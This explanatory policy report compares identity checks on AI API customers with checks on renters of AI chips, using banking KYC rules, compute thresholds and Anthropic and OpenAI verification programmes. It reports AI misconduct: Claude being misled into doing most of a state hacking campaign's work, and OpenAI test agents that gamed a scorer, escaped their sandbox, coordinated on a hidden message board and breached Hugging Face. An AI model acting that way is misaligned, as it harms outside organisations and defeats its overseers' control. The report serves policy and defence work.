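# Identity checks on users of AI models and on renters of AI computing power: a comparison

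## The two points where identity can be checked

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks for artificial intelligence are procedures a company uses to identify who is buying access to an AI model, or to the computing power that produces and runs one, and to monitor what that customer does with it. The idea comes from banking, where the law requires banks to identify their customers and report suspicious ones. Researchers and governments have extended it to AI mainly because a capable model can help with cyberattacks or weapons work, and because the United States restricts the export of advanced chips to companies from China and some other countries.

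A company can check a customer's identity when the customer rents a large number of AI chips or opens an account to query a model. The first check is called compute verification and often extends to who owns the customer. The second is called API verification, after the application programming interface (API) through which the customer's software sends requests to a model running on someone else's computers.

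### From chips to a user's request

Building a large AI model takes thousands of AI chips, installed in a data centre and linked by a fast network. Some AI developers own such data centres, while many others rent the use of chips from a company called a compute provider. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) listed Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Oracle among the firms with the most advanced computing power. Customers use the rented chips over a network, which export lawyers call remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as using chips housed in another company's data centre without receiving the hardware, software or technology itself. The rental contract is the first point at which a company could check a customer's identity.

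The developer then runs a training program on the chips for weeks or months. The program feeds the model huge amounts of text and, batch by batch, slightly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

If the developer publishes a model's weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it and run it on their own or rented chips. Its users need no account with the developer, so the developer cannot verify them through its API, though a compute provider can still check the identity of customers who rent chips to run it. If the developer does not publish the weights, the model is hosted, and customers can query it while the weights stay with the company running it.

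To offer a hosted model, the company loads the weights onto chips, which it may again have rented, and opens an API. A customer creates an account, adds a means of payment and sends a prompt, and the company's machines run the model and return the output. The account is the second point where a company could check a customer's identity. The person who typed the prompt may not be the account holder, however. They may be using an app that the account holder built, or buying from a reseller, who buys access and sells it on without the provider seeing the end customer.

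### KYC as banks practise it

In the United States, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, enforces the customer identity checks required of banks. Its guidance page *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four core requirements. A bank must identify its customer and verify the customer's identity. When the customer is a company, the bank must also identify and verify the company's beneficial owners, the people who own or control it. It must understand the nature and purpose of the relationship well enough to draw up a risk profile. It must also monitor the account to report suspicious transactions and keep the customer's details up to date.

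FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) define a company's beneficial owners as everyone who holds, directly or indirectly, 25% or more of its equity, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. A company therefore has between one and five beneficial owners. Indirect stakes are added together. In FinCEN's example, Betty holds 20% of a customer through one company and 16⅔% through another, a total of 36⅔%, so the bank must identify her. Carl, who holds 16⅔% through a single company, is below the 25% threshold. For each beneficial owner, the bank collects a name, date of birth, address and government identification number.

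The check is less strict than the definition. The bank may accept what the customer's representative says about the ownership structure without investigating, unless it knows of something that casts doubt on the answer. It may accept a photocopied passport for an owner who is absent. Since February 2026 a bank may also skip the ownership check when an existing customer opens another account, unless new facts or its own risk procedures call for one. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

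BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, has sketched what such duties could mean for a company hosting a model, and Egan and Heim drew up a longer list for compute providers. Both are proposals. Set against the banks' duties, with monitoring and reporting as separate rows, they look like this:

| Duty | Company hosting a model (BlueDot Impact) | Compute provider (Egan and Heim) |
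|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | An uploaded identity document or a photo of the user | Proof of incorporation, registered office, directors, tax number |
| Find the owner | No counterpart in the list | Name, birth date, nationality, home address and identification number of each beneficial owner |
| Understand the purpose | Intended use, with evidence of responsible use of high-risk capabilities | Outline of what the computing power is for, and details of anyone the customer sublets it to |
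| Monitor | Suspicious patterns in prompts and outputs | Orders that outgrow the stated project; use that looks like training when the customer declared something else |
| Report | Suspicious activity report to law enforcement | Notice to the government of customers that match a "high-risk" profile |

The cell is empty because many accounts with a model company belong to private individuals, who have no shareholders. The closest equivalent to a hidden owner is a hidden user behind a reseller or an app, and a 25% rule does not help to find one. Customers who rent thousands of chips are nearly always companies, and Egan and Heim expect them to have ownership papers ready because their banks already ask for these.

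Even for companies, the banks' definition does not fit every purpose. The US rule on rented chips of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. It applies where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia and Iran. If the customer were a subsidiary of a Chinese company with thousands of small shareholders, none holding 25%, a bank would record only one senior manager. The export rule would apply because the parent has its headquarters in China.

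Reporting needs an office that can read the reports and act on them. FinCEN does this for banks, acting as regulator, investigator and intelligence unit. Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to build up the staff and expertise to run a scheme for computing power.

### What each company can see

A company that hosts a model holds the customer's account details and payment records, and its machines process every prompt and output. How long it keeps the prompts and outputs, and which staff may read them, depends on its policies and contracts. Access to this content makes monitoring much more informative than it is in a data centre, because a series of prompts about breaking into a hospital's network is suspicious whoever sent it. It also makes the identity check intrusive. BlueDot Impact points out that people use chatbots as therapists or close friends, and that attaching such conversations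 to a verified identity could cause a range of privacy harms, though it doubts that these conversations need the dangerous capabilities that would justify a check. The company cannot see what the customer does with an answer.

A compute provider sees the outside of the work. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that non-confidential information, most of which providers already have, can establish two things about a customer's computing job: its type, such as large-scale training or the running of a finished model, and the amount of computing it has used. The data come in layers of very different quality, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*:

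- Customer details such as name, billing address, card number and internet address. Providers collect all of these, and customers can fake many of them.
- The hardware ordered and the hours of use. Providers need these for the bill, and a customer can hardly alter them, if at all.
- Power consumption and traffic between machines. Providers record these to keep the equipment healthy. A customer can disguise them, probably at some cost in speed.
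- Activity inside individual machines, such as how busy each chip is. Some providers collect this already.
- The customer's code and data. Providers typically cannot keep or inspect these, by design.

A compute provider is much more certain of how much computing power a customer uses than of who the customer is. This is why proposals for compute verification rely on corporate records and enhanced background checks rather than on the details a customer enters at sign-up.

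A provider may be able to infer the type of work a customer is running from its chip use and network traffic. In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* predicted that a frontier training run, one that produces a model at the leading edge of capability, would occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. Researchers have trained software to recognise jobs from such patterns. On a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, one set of classifiers was 95% accurate at telling apart AI workloads of ten model designs. Heim and colleagues cautioned that the researchers had mostly generated the data by running the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator. The task would be harder if a customer tried to hide its work. A provider that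 correctly recognises a training run still does not know what the model is learning to do.

### Requests, FLOP and TPP

The two kinds of company also sell in very different units. Model companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, a prompt and answer totaling 500 tokens cost a quarter of a cent. Jobs that take a model many steps cost more, but a customer can still start with a few dollars. By contrast, Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. An identity check that takes a clerk an hour would add very little to the cost of a contract that size, but it would use up all the revenue from many small API accounts.

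The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations its chips perform, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation, typically an addition or a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for AI training, performs roughly 1,000 trillion (10¹⁵) operations a second at its peak, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour at full speed.

Real runs are far larger, and chips seldom work at full speed. In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimated that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach it, with the chips delivering 34% of their peak. At the rounded speed used above and the same 34%, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so the estimate looks somewhat high and about 40,000 chips might be enough. Egan and Heim note that providers bill by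 the chip-hour, so providers can work out a customer's total FLOP without looking at its data.

US export rules measure the capacity of the chips rather than the size of the computing job. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. An H100 performing 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. If a chip doubles its speed by switching to 8-bit numbers, its TPP stays the same, so a manufacturer cannot raise the figure by using less precise arithmetic. The threshold in the November 2026 rule is 12 million TPP, the combined rating of 750 H100s. The news site TechCrunch's conversion, which appears in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), gives the same number.

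FLOP measures an amount of work, while TPP measures the rate at which hardware can do it, so converting a threshold from one to the other requires specifying a time. A customer running 750 H100s at full speed would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

### Companies that stand at both points

Large cloud companies rent out chips and also sell access to hosted models, including models that other firms developed. Amazon's Bedrock service offers Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, and Microsoft's Azure offers OpenAI's. A customer can use a single cloud account both to query a model and to rent a cluster of chips. The cloud company could use one identity file for both sales, but it would see less of what the customer does with the chips. It processes the prompts sent to a hosted model, whereas it would normally not look inside a job run on rented chips.

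When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, the cloud company holds the account and the payment record. The model's developer then depends on the cloud company's identity check, unless their contract gives the developer the customer's details. A developer that serves its model from rented chips is a single customer to the compute provider, however many users it has, and the provider cannot see those users directly.

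Some companies train their own models in their own data centres, so there is no rental contract to attach a check to. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might keep records of this in-house use under the same scheme, and *Governing Through the Cloud* also argues that a company should not escape oversight by labelling its computing as internal. Because the user's identity is already known in these cases, the records would instead show how large a training run the company had carried out.

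## Which actors and risks each check can reach

API verification and compute verification are both called KYC, which makes their different aims easy to confuse. A company that checks who queries its model is trying to prevent misuse of a model that already exists, and this check will not reveal a secret training run. A compute provider that checks who rents thousands of chips can help a government learn who is building the next model, but this will not stop a hacker who types requests into a chatbot. Egan and Heim designed their scheme only for AI development and excluded the computing power that companies use to run finished models.

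A check can reach an actor only if that actor needs something from the company that runs it. The table applies this test to nine actors. "Yes" means that the actor has to deal with a company that could check its identity. The company might still accept an actor whose papers are false, or whose genuine papers show nothing suspicious.

| Actor | Must pass API verification? | Must pass compute verification? | Why |
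|---|---|---|---|
| Individual seeking help with a weapon or a cyberattack | Yes, if the model is hosted | No | Needs an account; the model company supplies the chips |
| State hacking group using a hosted model | Yes | No | Needs accounts, and has more means of disguising who holds them |
| Foreign AI company copying a model through its outputs | Yes | Only if it rents the chips for training | Needs a large number of answers first, then computing power |
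| Foreign AI company training on rented chips | No | Yes | Needs a rental contract and nobody else's model |
| Domestic company training a dangerous model unannounced | No | Only if it rents the chips | Its identity is no secret; the size of its training run may be |
| Developer that owns its chips | No | No | Has no rental contract |
| User of an open-weight model | No, unless another company hosts the model for the user | Only for a very large rental | Can download the weights without an account and run them on few chips |
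| Thief of weights | No | Only if the thief rents many chips afterwards | Takes the files directly and never uses the API |
| Developer whose own agents cause harm | No | Only as an ordinary tenant, if it rents its chips | No customer takes part in the harm |

### State groups and criminals on hosted models

The best-documented case of a state group using a hosted model comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking operation by a group it labelled GTG-1002 and judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored. The group had built an attack program around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having its Claude models write and run software. After a human operator entered a target, the program divided the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning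 a network or testing a password, and assigned them to several copies of Claude.

Claude searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People stepped in at a few points, such as to approve the move from scanning to breaking in and to decide which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At peak times, Anthropic recorded thousands of requests, several a second. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

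Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it identified them during a ten-day investigation, and notified the authorities and affected organisations. It did not say how many accounts the group held, what names or payment details they had given, or whether the group had bought access through a reseller. It is therefore unclear whether an identity check at sign-up would have kept the group out. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack led to its detection, which is evidence for monitoring, the fourth of the banks' duties, rather than for identification.

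The operators persuaded Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences, and Claude had only their word for it. Such firms make much the same requests as attackers do. BlueDot Impact uses almost this example to explain why a model company might want to know its customers: a genuine security firm may use AI to find weaknesses at a bank so that the bank can fix them, but an unknown customer in North Korea should not get the same help. If Anthropic had held a verified employer on file, it could have checked the claim against that record, and the group would have needed a real security firm or a convincing fake one. A state could probably arrange that, but a lone criminal might not be able to.

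Lone criminals now matter more than they did in 2025. Anthropic concluded in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Freely downloadable software now reproduces much of the program that GTG-1002 had to build. In one state case, a group that Anthropic connected to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it.

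In another case, Anthropic disrupted criminals it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole a victim's API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software to a model company, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check on the account holder would have identified the victim rather than the attackers.

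Anthropic's records suggest that a company could miss attackers if it limited the burden of identity checks by verifying only customers who looked capable of serious harm, or only those using its strongest models. Anthropic concluded from 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 that technical skill no longer separates low-risk actors from high-risk ones, who now differ in how well they orchestrate the AI's work. The attackers in every cyber case in the 2026 report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which carry extra safeguards, so a check confined to those two would have covered none of these attackers.

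### What a novice gains from a model

The value of API verification against an individual depends on how much the model would have helped them. For biological weapons, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

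The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. The tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

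The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI access completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered it, to 2.62.

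Only nine people finished the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers expected when they chose the trial's size based on completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. If AI access had doubled a participant's odds of finishing, a trial with so few completions would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. A finding of no significant difference is therefore compatible with a substantial effect.

The models have also changed. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and received GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark results into a single index of general capability, scores o3 at 147 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, at 158. The index does not measure help in a laboratory, so it does not show how much better the AI group would do today. But in 2025 the models often gave participants wrong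 DNA sequences and reagents, which held them back, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make fewer such errors. Participants also had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. A more practised user might have got more out of the same systems.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt because the laboratory was ready to use and the participants did not have to obtain materials or join the separate steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. It suggests that in mid-2025 a company would have prevented little by verifying novices who asked about biology, but it is weak evidence about late 2026. Real attempts do occur. The Florida radio station WDBO reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons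 and had tightened the restrictions on such research in its latest models. The case for verifying individuals is currently better supported for cyberattacks, because Anthropic has documented intrusions in which the model did most of the work, so the benefit to attackers does not have to be inferred from a trial.

### How long a hosted model stays ahead

All of this assumes that the attacker needs a hosted model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much an attacker would lose by using an open-weight model instead in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights. The developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who hold the weights can often undo that training.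 AISI did not need to do so, because a few repeated attempts were enough when the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task.

API verification can therefore protect only the lead that hosted models have over the best open-weight model. AISI measured that lead on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, which range from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the strongest hosted models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI's tests had shown a gap of six to ten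 months for most of 2025.

Other measurements fall in the same range. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months since January, a gap of 8 points on its general index. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent figure, from October 2026. On a separate index for cyber capabilities, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the best hosted models of six to seven months earlier. The two Epoch AI indices measure different things, so the October figure does not show that the gap has widened since May.

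The group behind the GTG-1002 campaign was at work in September 2025, so it cannot have used a model newer than that. By June 2026 anyone could download a model that matched one from November 2025 on AISI's simulated attack. A group repeating the campaign today could probably do it without an account at Anthropic or any other model company, in which case even perfect verification by all of them would not stop it. This is less certain because AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who respond to the attack. Cost would not hold the group back, since AISI put the price of a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

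Identity checks on renters of computing power do little to fill the gap. A customer who spends $46 on an attack uses a tiny fraction of 750 H100s, the threshold in the US rule of November 2026. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying users could check their identities, but a user who objected could switch hosts or run the model privately.

API verification can still delay access to the newest capabilities, which is sometimes valuable. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cautioned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match them as quickly. Until they do, defenders with access to the hosted models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally strong tools. BlueDot Impact proposes customer checks for this interval, with companies opening access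 more widely once society has adapted to a capability and it is no longer dangerous. The interval ends when open-weight models catch up, whether or not society has adapted. Verification is therefore most useful in the first months after a large advance in hosted models, and is of little use for a given capability once an open-weight model has matched it.

### Companies building a model

A company that trains its own model on rented chips may never query anyone else's, so API verification misses it. If the company is foreign, a check can work at the rental contract. Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could use chips through the cloud that US rules would not let them buy, and the November 2026 rule now mainly targets Chinese firms' renting of chips abroad. They also saw an advantage in controlling rentals, because a compute provider can cut a customer off at any time,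 whereas a government cannot retrieve a chip after export or dictate its use.

A foreign company can also build a model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic has accused Chinese companies including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying Claude. The distiller needs accounts with the developer of the model it copies, and chips for training. API verification can help the developer identify who is trying to build a competitor and deny them the outputs. If the distiller also rents its chips, the compute provider has a second opportunity to identify it, though how much that adds depends on whether the provider and the developer share information.

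Compute verification has a harder time catching a domestic company that trains a dangerous model without telling anyone. The company can give its real name, owners and address, and pass. The November 2026 rule would not apply to it, because its headquarters are not in a restricted country. A provider could expose it only by reporting how much computing the company uses. Egan and Heim had this in mind when they described the compute provider as a checkpoint for future safety rules that take effect above a certain amount of computing. They added that a government could use the same records to verify that leading companies keep their voluntary safety commitments.

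The amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, however. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than 6% of the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 executive order and less than a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, yet Kimi K2.5 scores within two points of GPT-5 on the general index. A rule that required reports only above 10²⁶ FLOP would miss a company training a similar model, however quickly it did so. A threshold on the number of chips would work better. If 750 H100s delivered 34% of their peak speed, as in the *Governing Through the Cloud* estimate, they would take about nine months to perform 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a company that wanted to finish sooner would have to rent more chips and exceed the threshold.

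A developer that owns its chips goes through neither check, whatever it trains. Egan and Heim suggested in-house records and left open the possibility of extending their scheme to companies that supply the hardware. The seller would then check each buyer once, at purchase. It would learn who had the chips but would normally not see what the buyer later did with them.

### Harm without a customer

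A thief who copies a model's weights bypasses the API and is then in the same position as the user of an open-weight model, except that the stolen model may be as good as the best hosted one. Compute verification becomes relevant only if the thief rents many chips, for example to train the model further or offer it to many users. A stolen API key is less serious for the model company, which still processes every prompt and can cancel the key. The company cannot cancel stolen weights, so protection depends on the security of the machines that store them. Those machines may belong to a compute provider, and Egan and Heim argued that the cybersecurity promises leading US AI companies made in 2023 would be effective only if compute providers kept them too.

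In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents, AI models that carry out actions on a computer by themselves, attacked another company with no customer involved. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, some of which may be impossible to solve. The Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents turned an internal file-sharing system into a message board, found a way out of the test environment to the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

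The investigators concluded that the agents were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, not to get the answers. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. One agent found login credentials for Hugging Face and designed a dataset upload that made the site's server return unrelated files. Hundreds of other agents then used the method. According to CyberScoop, the agents later ran their own code on one of Hugging Face's machines and stole credentials for its cloud systems.

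API verification would not have helped because OpenAI was running both models itself. CyberScoop reports that the model mainly responsible was an internal one that a small number of OpenAI staff used for research and that the company never intended to release to the public. The second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has since gone on sale, but in July it was also running in OpenAI's own test. Compute verification would not have helped either, because if OpenAI had rented the chips, its provider would have confirmed that the customer was a well-known AI company running AI models.

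Hugging Face already knew OpenAI as a customer. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data. An internal alert came on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. The company has since said that some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner, and that it now monitors its agents' reasoning and actions more closely and isolates its tests better. Those measures address the failure directly and are the developer's responsibility.

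Compute verification could also matter if an AI system tried to obtain chips for itself. In 2023, Egan and Heim gave the example of a model that spreads like a computer worm and looks for computing power on which to copy itself. A provider that dealt only with legitimate legal entities would turn it away at sign-up. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, however, took existing credentials instead of signing up, and a provider would attribute a request made with stolen cloud credentials to the customer who owned them.

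## Checking the people and companies that query a hosted model

A company that hosts a model and wants to know its customers must decide whom to check, what evidence to accept, how to ensure that only the verified customer uses the account, and how to respond to misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI publish many of their answers to these questions, most of which date from 2026.

### Choosing whom to check

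A company could check the identity of every account holder. The check would then include attackers who behave like ordinary users, and the records would exist before anyone needed them. But the company would have to demand a passport from a student who wants help with an essay, and some customers would leave. When Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in mid-April 2026, many users objected online and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions, according to the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper.

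Anthropic checks identity only in some cases. Its *Identity verification on Claude* describes these in broad terms: access to certain capabilities, routine checks on the integrity of the platform, and other safety and compliance measures. The company does not publish which capabilities or conduct prompt a request, which makes the check harder for attackers to avoid but also means that honest customers cannot foresee it. Since 8 July 2026, its privacy policy has also stated that it may ask users to confirm their age or identity. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, this change applies to consumer accounts but not to the Team and Enterprise plans or the developer platform. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Anthropic published the new policy on 8 June, so it was not a response to the government order of 12 June described below.

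A second approach is to check only customers who want a particular capability. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required verification from organisations that want its advanced models (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025). Most customers never face a check, and those who do have a reason to accept it. The drawback is that the company must know in advance which capabilities are dangerous and be able to separate them from the rest of the model.

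Suspicious behaviour can also trigger a check. Few people then have to show a document, but the company must first notice the behaviour, and by then the customer may already have what they wanted. An attacker who is asked for a document can also abandon the account. This trigger is probably more useful for clearing false alarms than for stopping attackers, because a genuine security firm can prove who it is and continue its work.

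Finally, a company could ask for identification above a certain volume of use. This could catch distillers and groups like GTG-1002, which send requests in bulk. A volume threshold is easy to apply, and most honest customers above it would be businesses with identification documents ready. But it would miss someone who needs only ten answers about a weapon, and an attacker could spread the work over several accounts. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's verification page mentions such a threshold.

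### Choosing the evidence

A payment card is the cheapest evidence to collect. Requiring one makes opening many accounts a little more expensive, but the card proves only that the customer can use it.

A government document with a live selfie is much stronger evidence of identity. Anthropic and OpenAI both require an original, physical document with a photograph, and both reject photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. Their refusal of photocopies is stricter than the rule for US banks. The selfie lets the checker compare the applicant's face with the portrait, so a stolen passport is not enough by itself.

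An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images for Anthropic. Anthropic sets the rules and can consult the records, for example during an appeal. For age checks, Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail and never sees the document. A company could run its identity checks the same way, which would protect users better but leave it with no name to give the police.

Companies have to show that they exist and that the applicant is authorized to act for them. Anthropic asks for the company's legal name, address and registration number, and for the applicant's own ID. According to *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may also request a tax number, official business documents and proof of the applicant's authority, compare them with public registers, and screen the applicant for risk. Neither list includes the customer's owners. A foreign AI developer could therefore pass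 by submitting accurate papers for a registered subsidiary, unless the screening identified the parent. Asking about ownership would be most useful against distillation, where the company that benefits may be the parent.

Both companies also examine what applicants do for a living when they seek access to the strongest cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two, called Blue and Red. Customers in both programmes get a model that refuses fewer security requests. The higher tiers cover penetration testing (attacking a computer system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a weakness).

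| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Identity or business check; description of the applicant's security work |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Proof of professional testing work; background checks; at most 75 users |
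| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Proof of authority to test such systems; review with the US government; at most 25 users |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Sorting weaknesses, analysing malware, checking repairs | Identity check and physical security key for individuals; review of organisations |
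| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Separate approval and stronger verification; a further approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model |

To get Red Team Access, a testing firm must provide proof in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a software vulnerability. A small firm without such proof must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm with a third party, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. Anthropic uses these rules to check the kind of claim that the GTG-1002 operators made to Claude.

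In the spring of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how many people to admit. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations with OpenAI's plan to admit anyone who passed the right level of verification. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) described access for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. A short list lets the company study every member, but it leaves out small hospitals and volunteers who maintain widely used software. By October Anthropic had opened its own tiers to individuals, and the two programmes now look much alike.

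### Keeping the account in the right hands

A thief who steals a verified account can act under the owner's name. Anthropic now requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting keys for that tier on 15 December 2026. Under the seven-day rule, the thieves in the ShinyHunters case would have lost access within a week unless they had also stolen the replacement.

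OpenAI requires individual members of Daybreak to sign in with a physical security key, a small device that must be present at login, and turns off passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply. The key requirement makes it harder to steal an account or lend it to someone remotely, though a member could still hand over the device.

The companies also limit what one approval covers. Under OpenAI's rules a person can verify only one account or organisation. The rule was looser in April 2025, when one document could verify one organisation every 90 days. At Anthropic an approval belongs to the organisation that applied for it, and an administrator assigns it to particular workspaces or staff roles. If an organisation on the developer platform exceeds the limit of 75 or 25 users, it loses the special access in all its workspaces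 until it is back within the limit.

The hardest users to tie to an account are those who reach the model through a customer's product. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to resell their access or build it into products for outsiders. Anthropic approves each outside service separately and does not yet accept applications for products whose users can prompt the model freely. Although Anthropic could verify customers who use its models through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, most organisations cannot use its programme there, because the programme normally requires people to review warnings from automatic monitoring and Bedrock does not allow such reviews.

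### Watching use, and refusing or banning

Monitoring depends on records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, even though this strains its relations with them. Everyone in its cyber programme must normally accept data retention too. OpenAI warns that access to its more permissive models may exclude uses that leave no record, especially through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about the user.

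Safety classifiers do some of the monitoring while the model is working. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and that it made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Verification changes the setting, so a verified penetration tester can send a prompt that the classifiers would block from anyone else.

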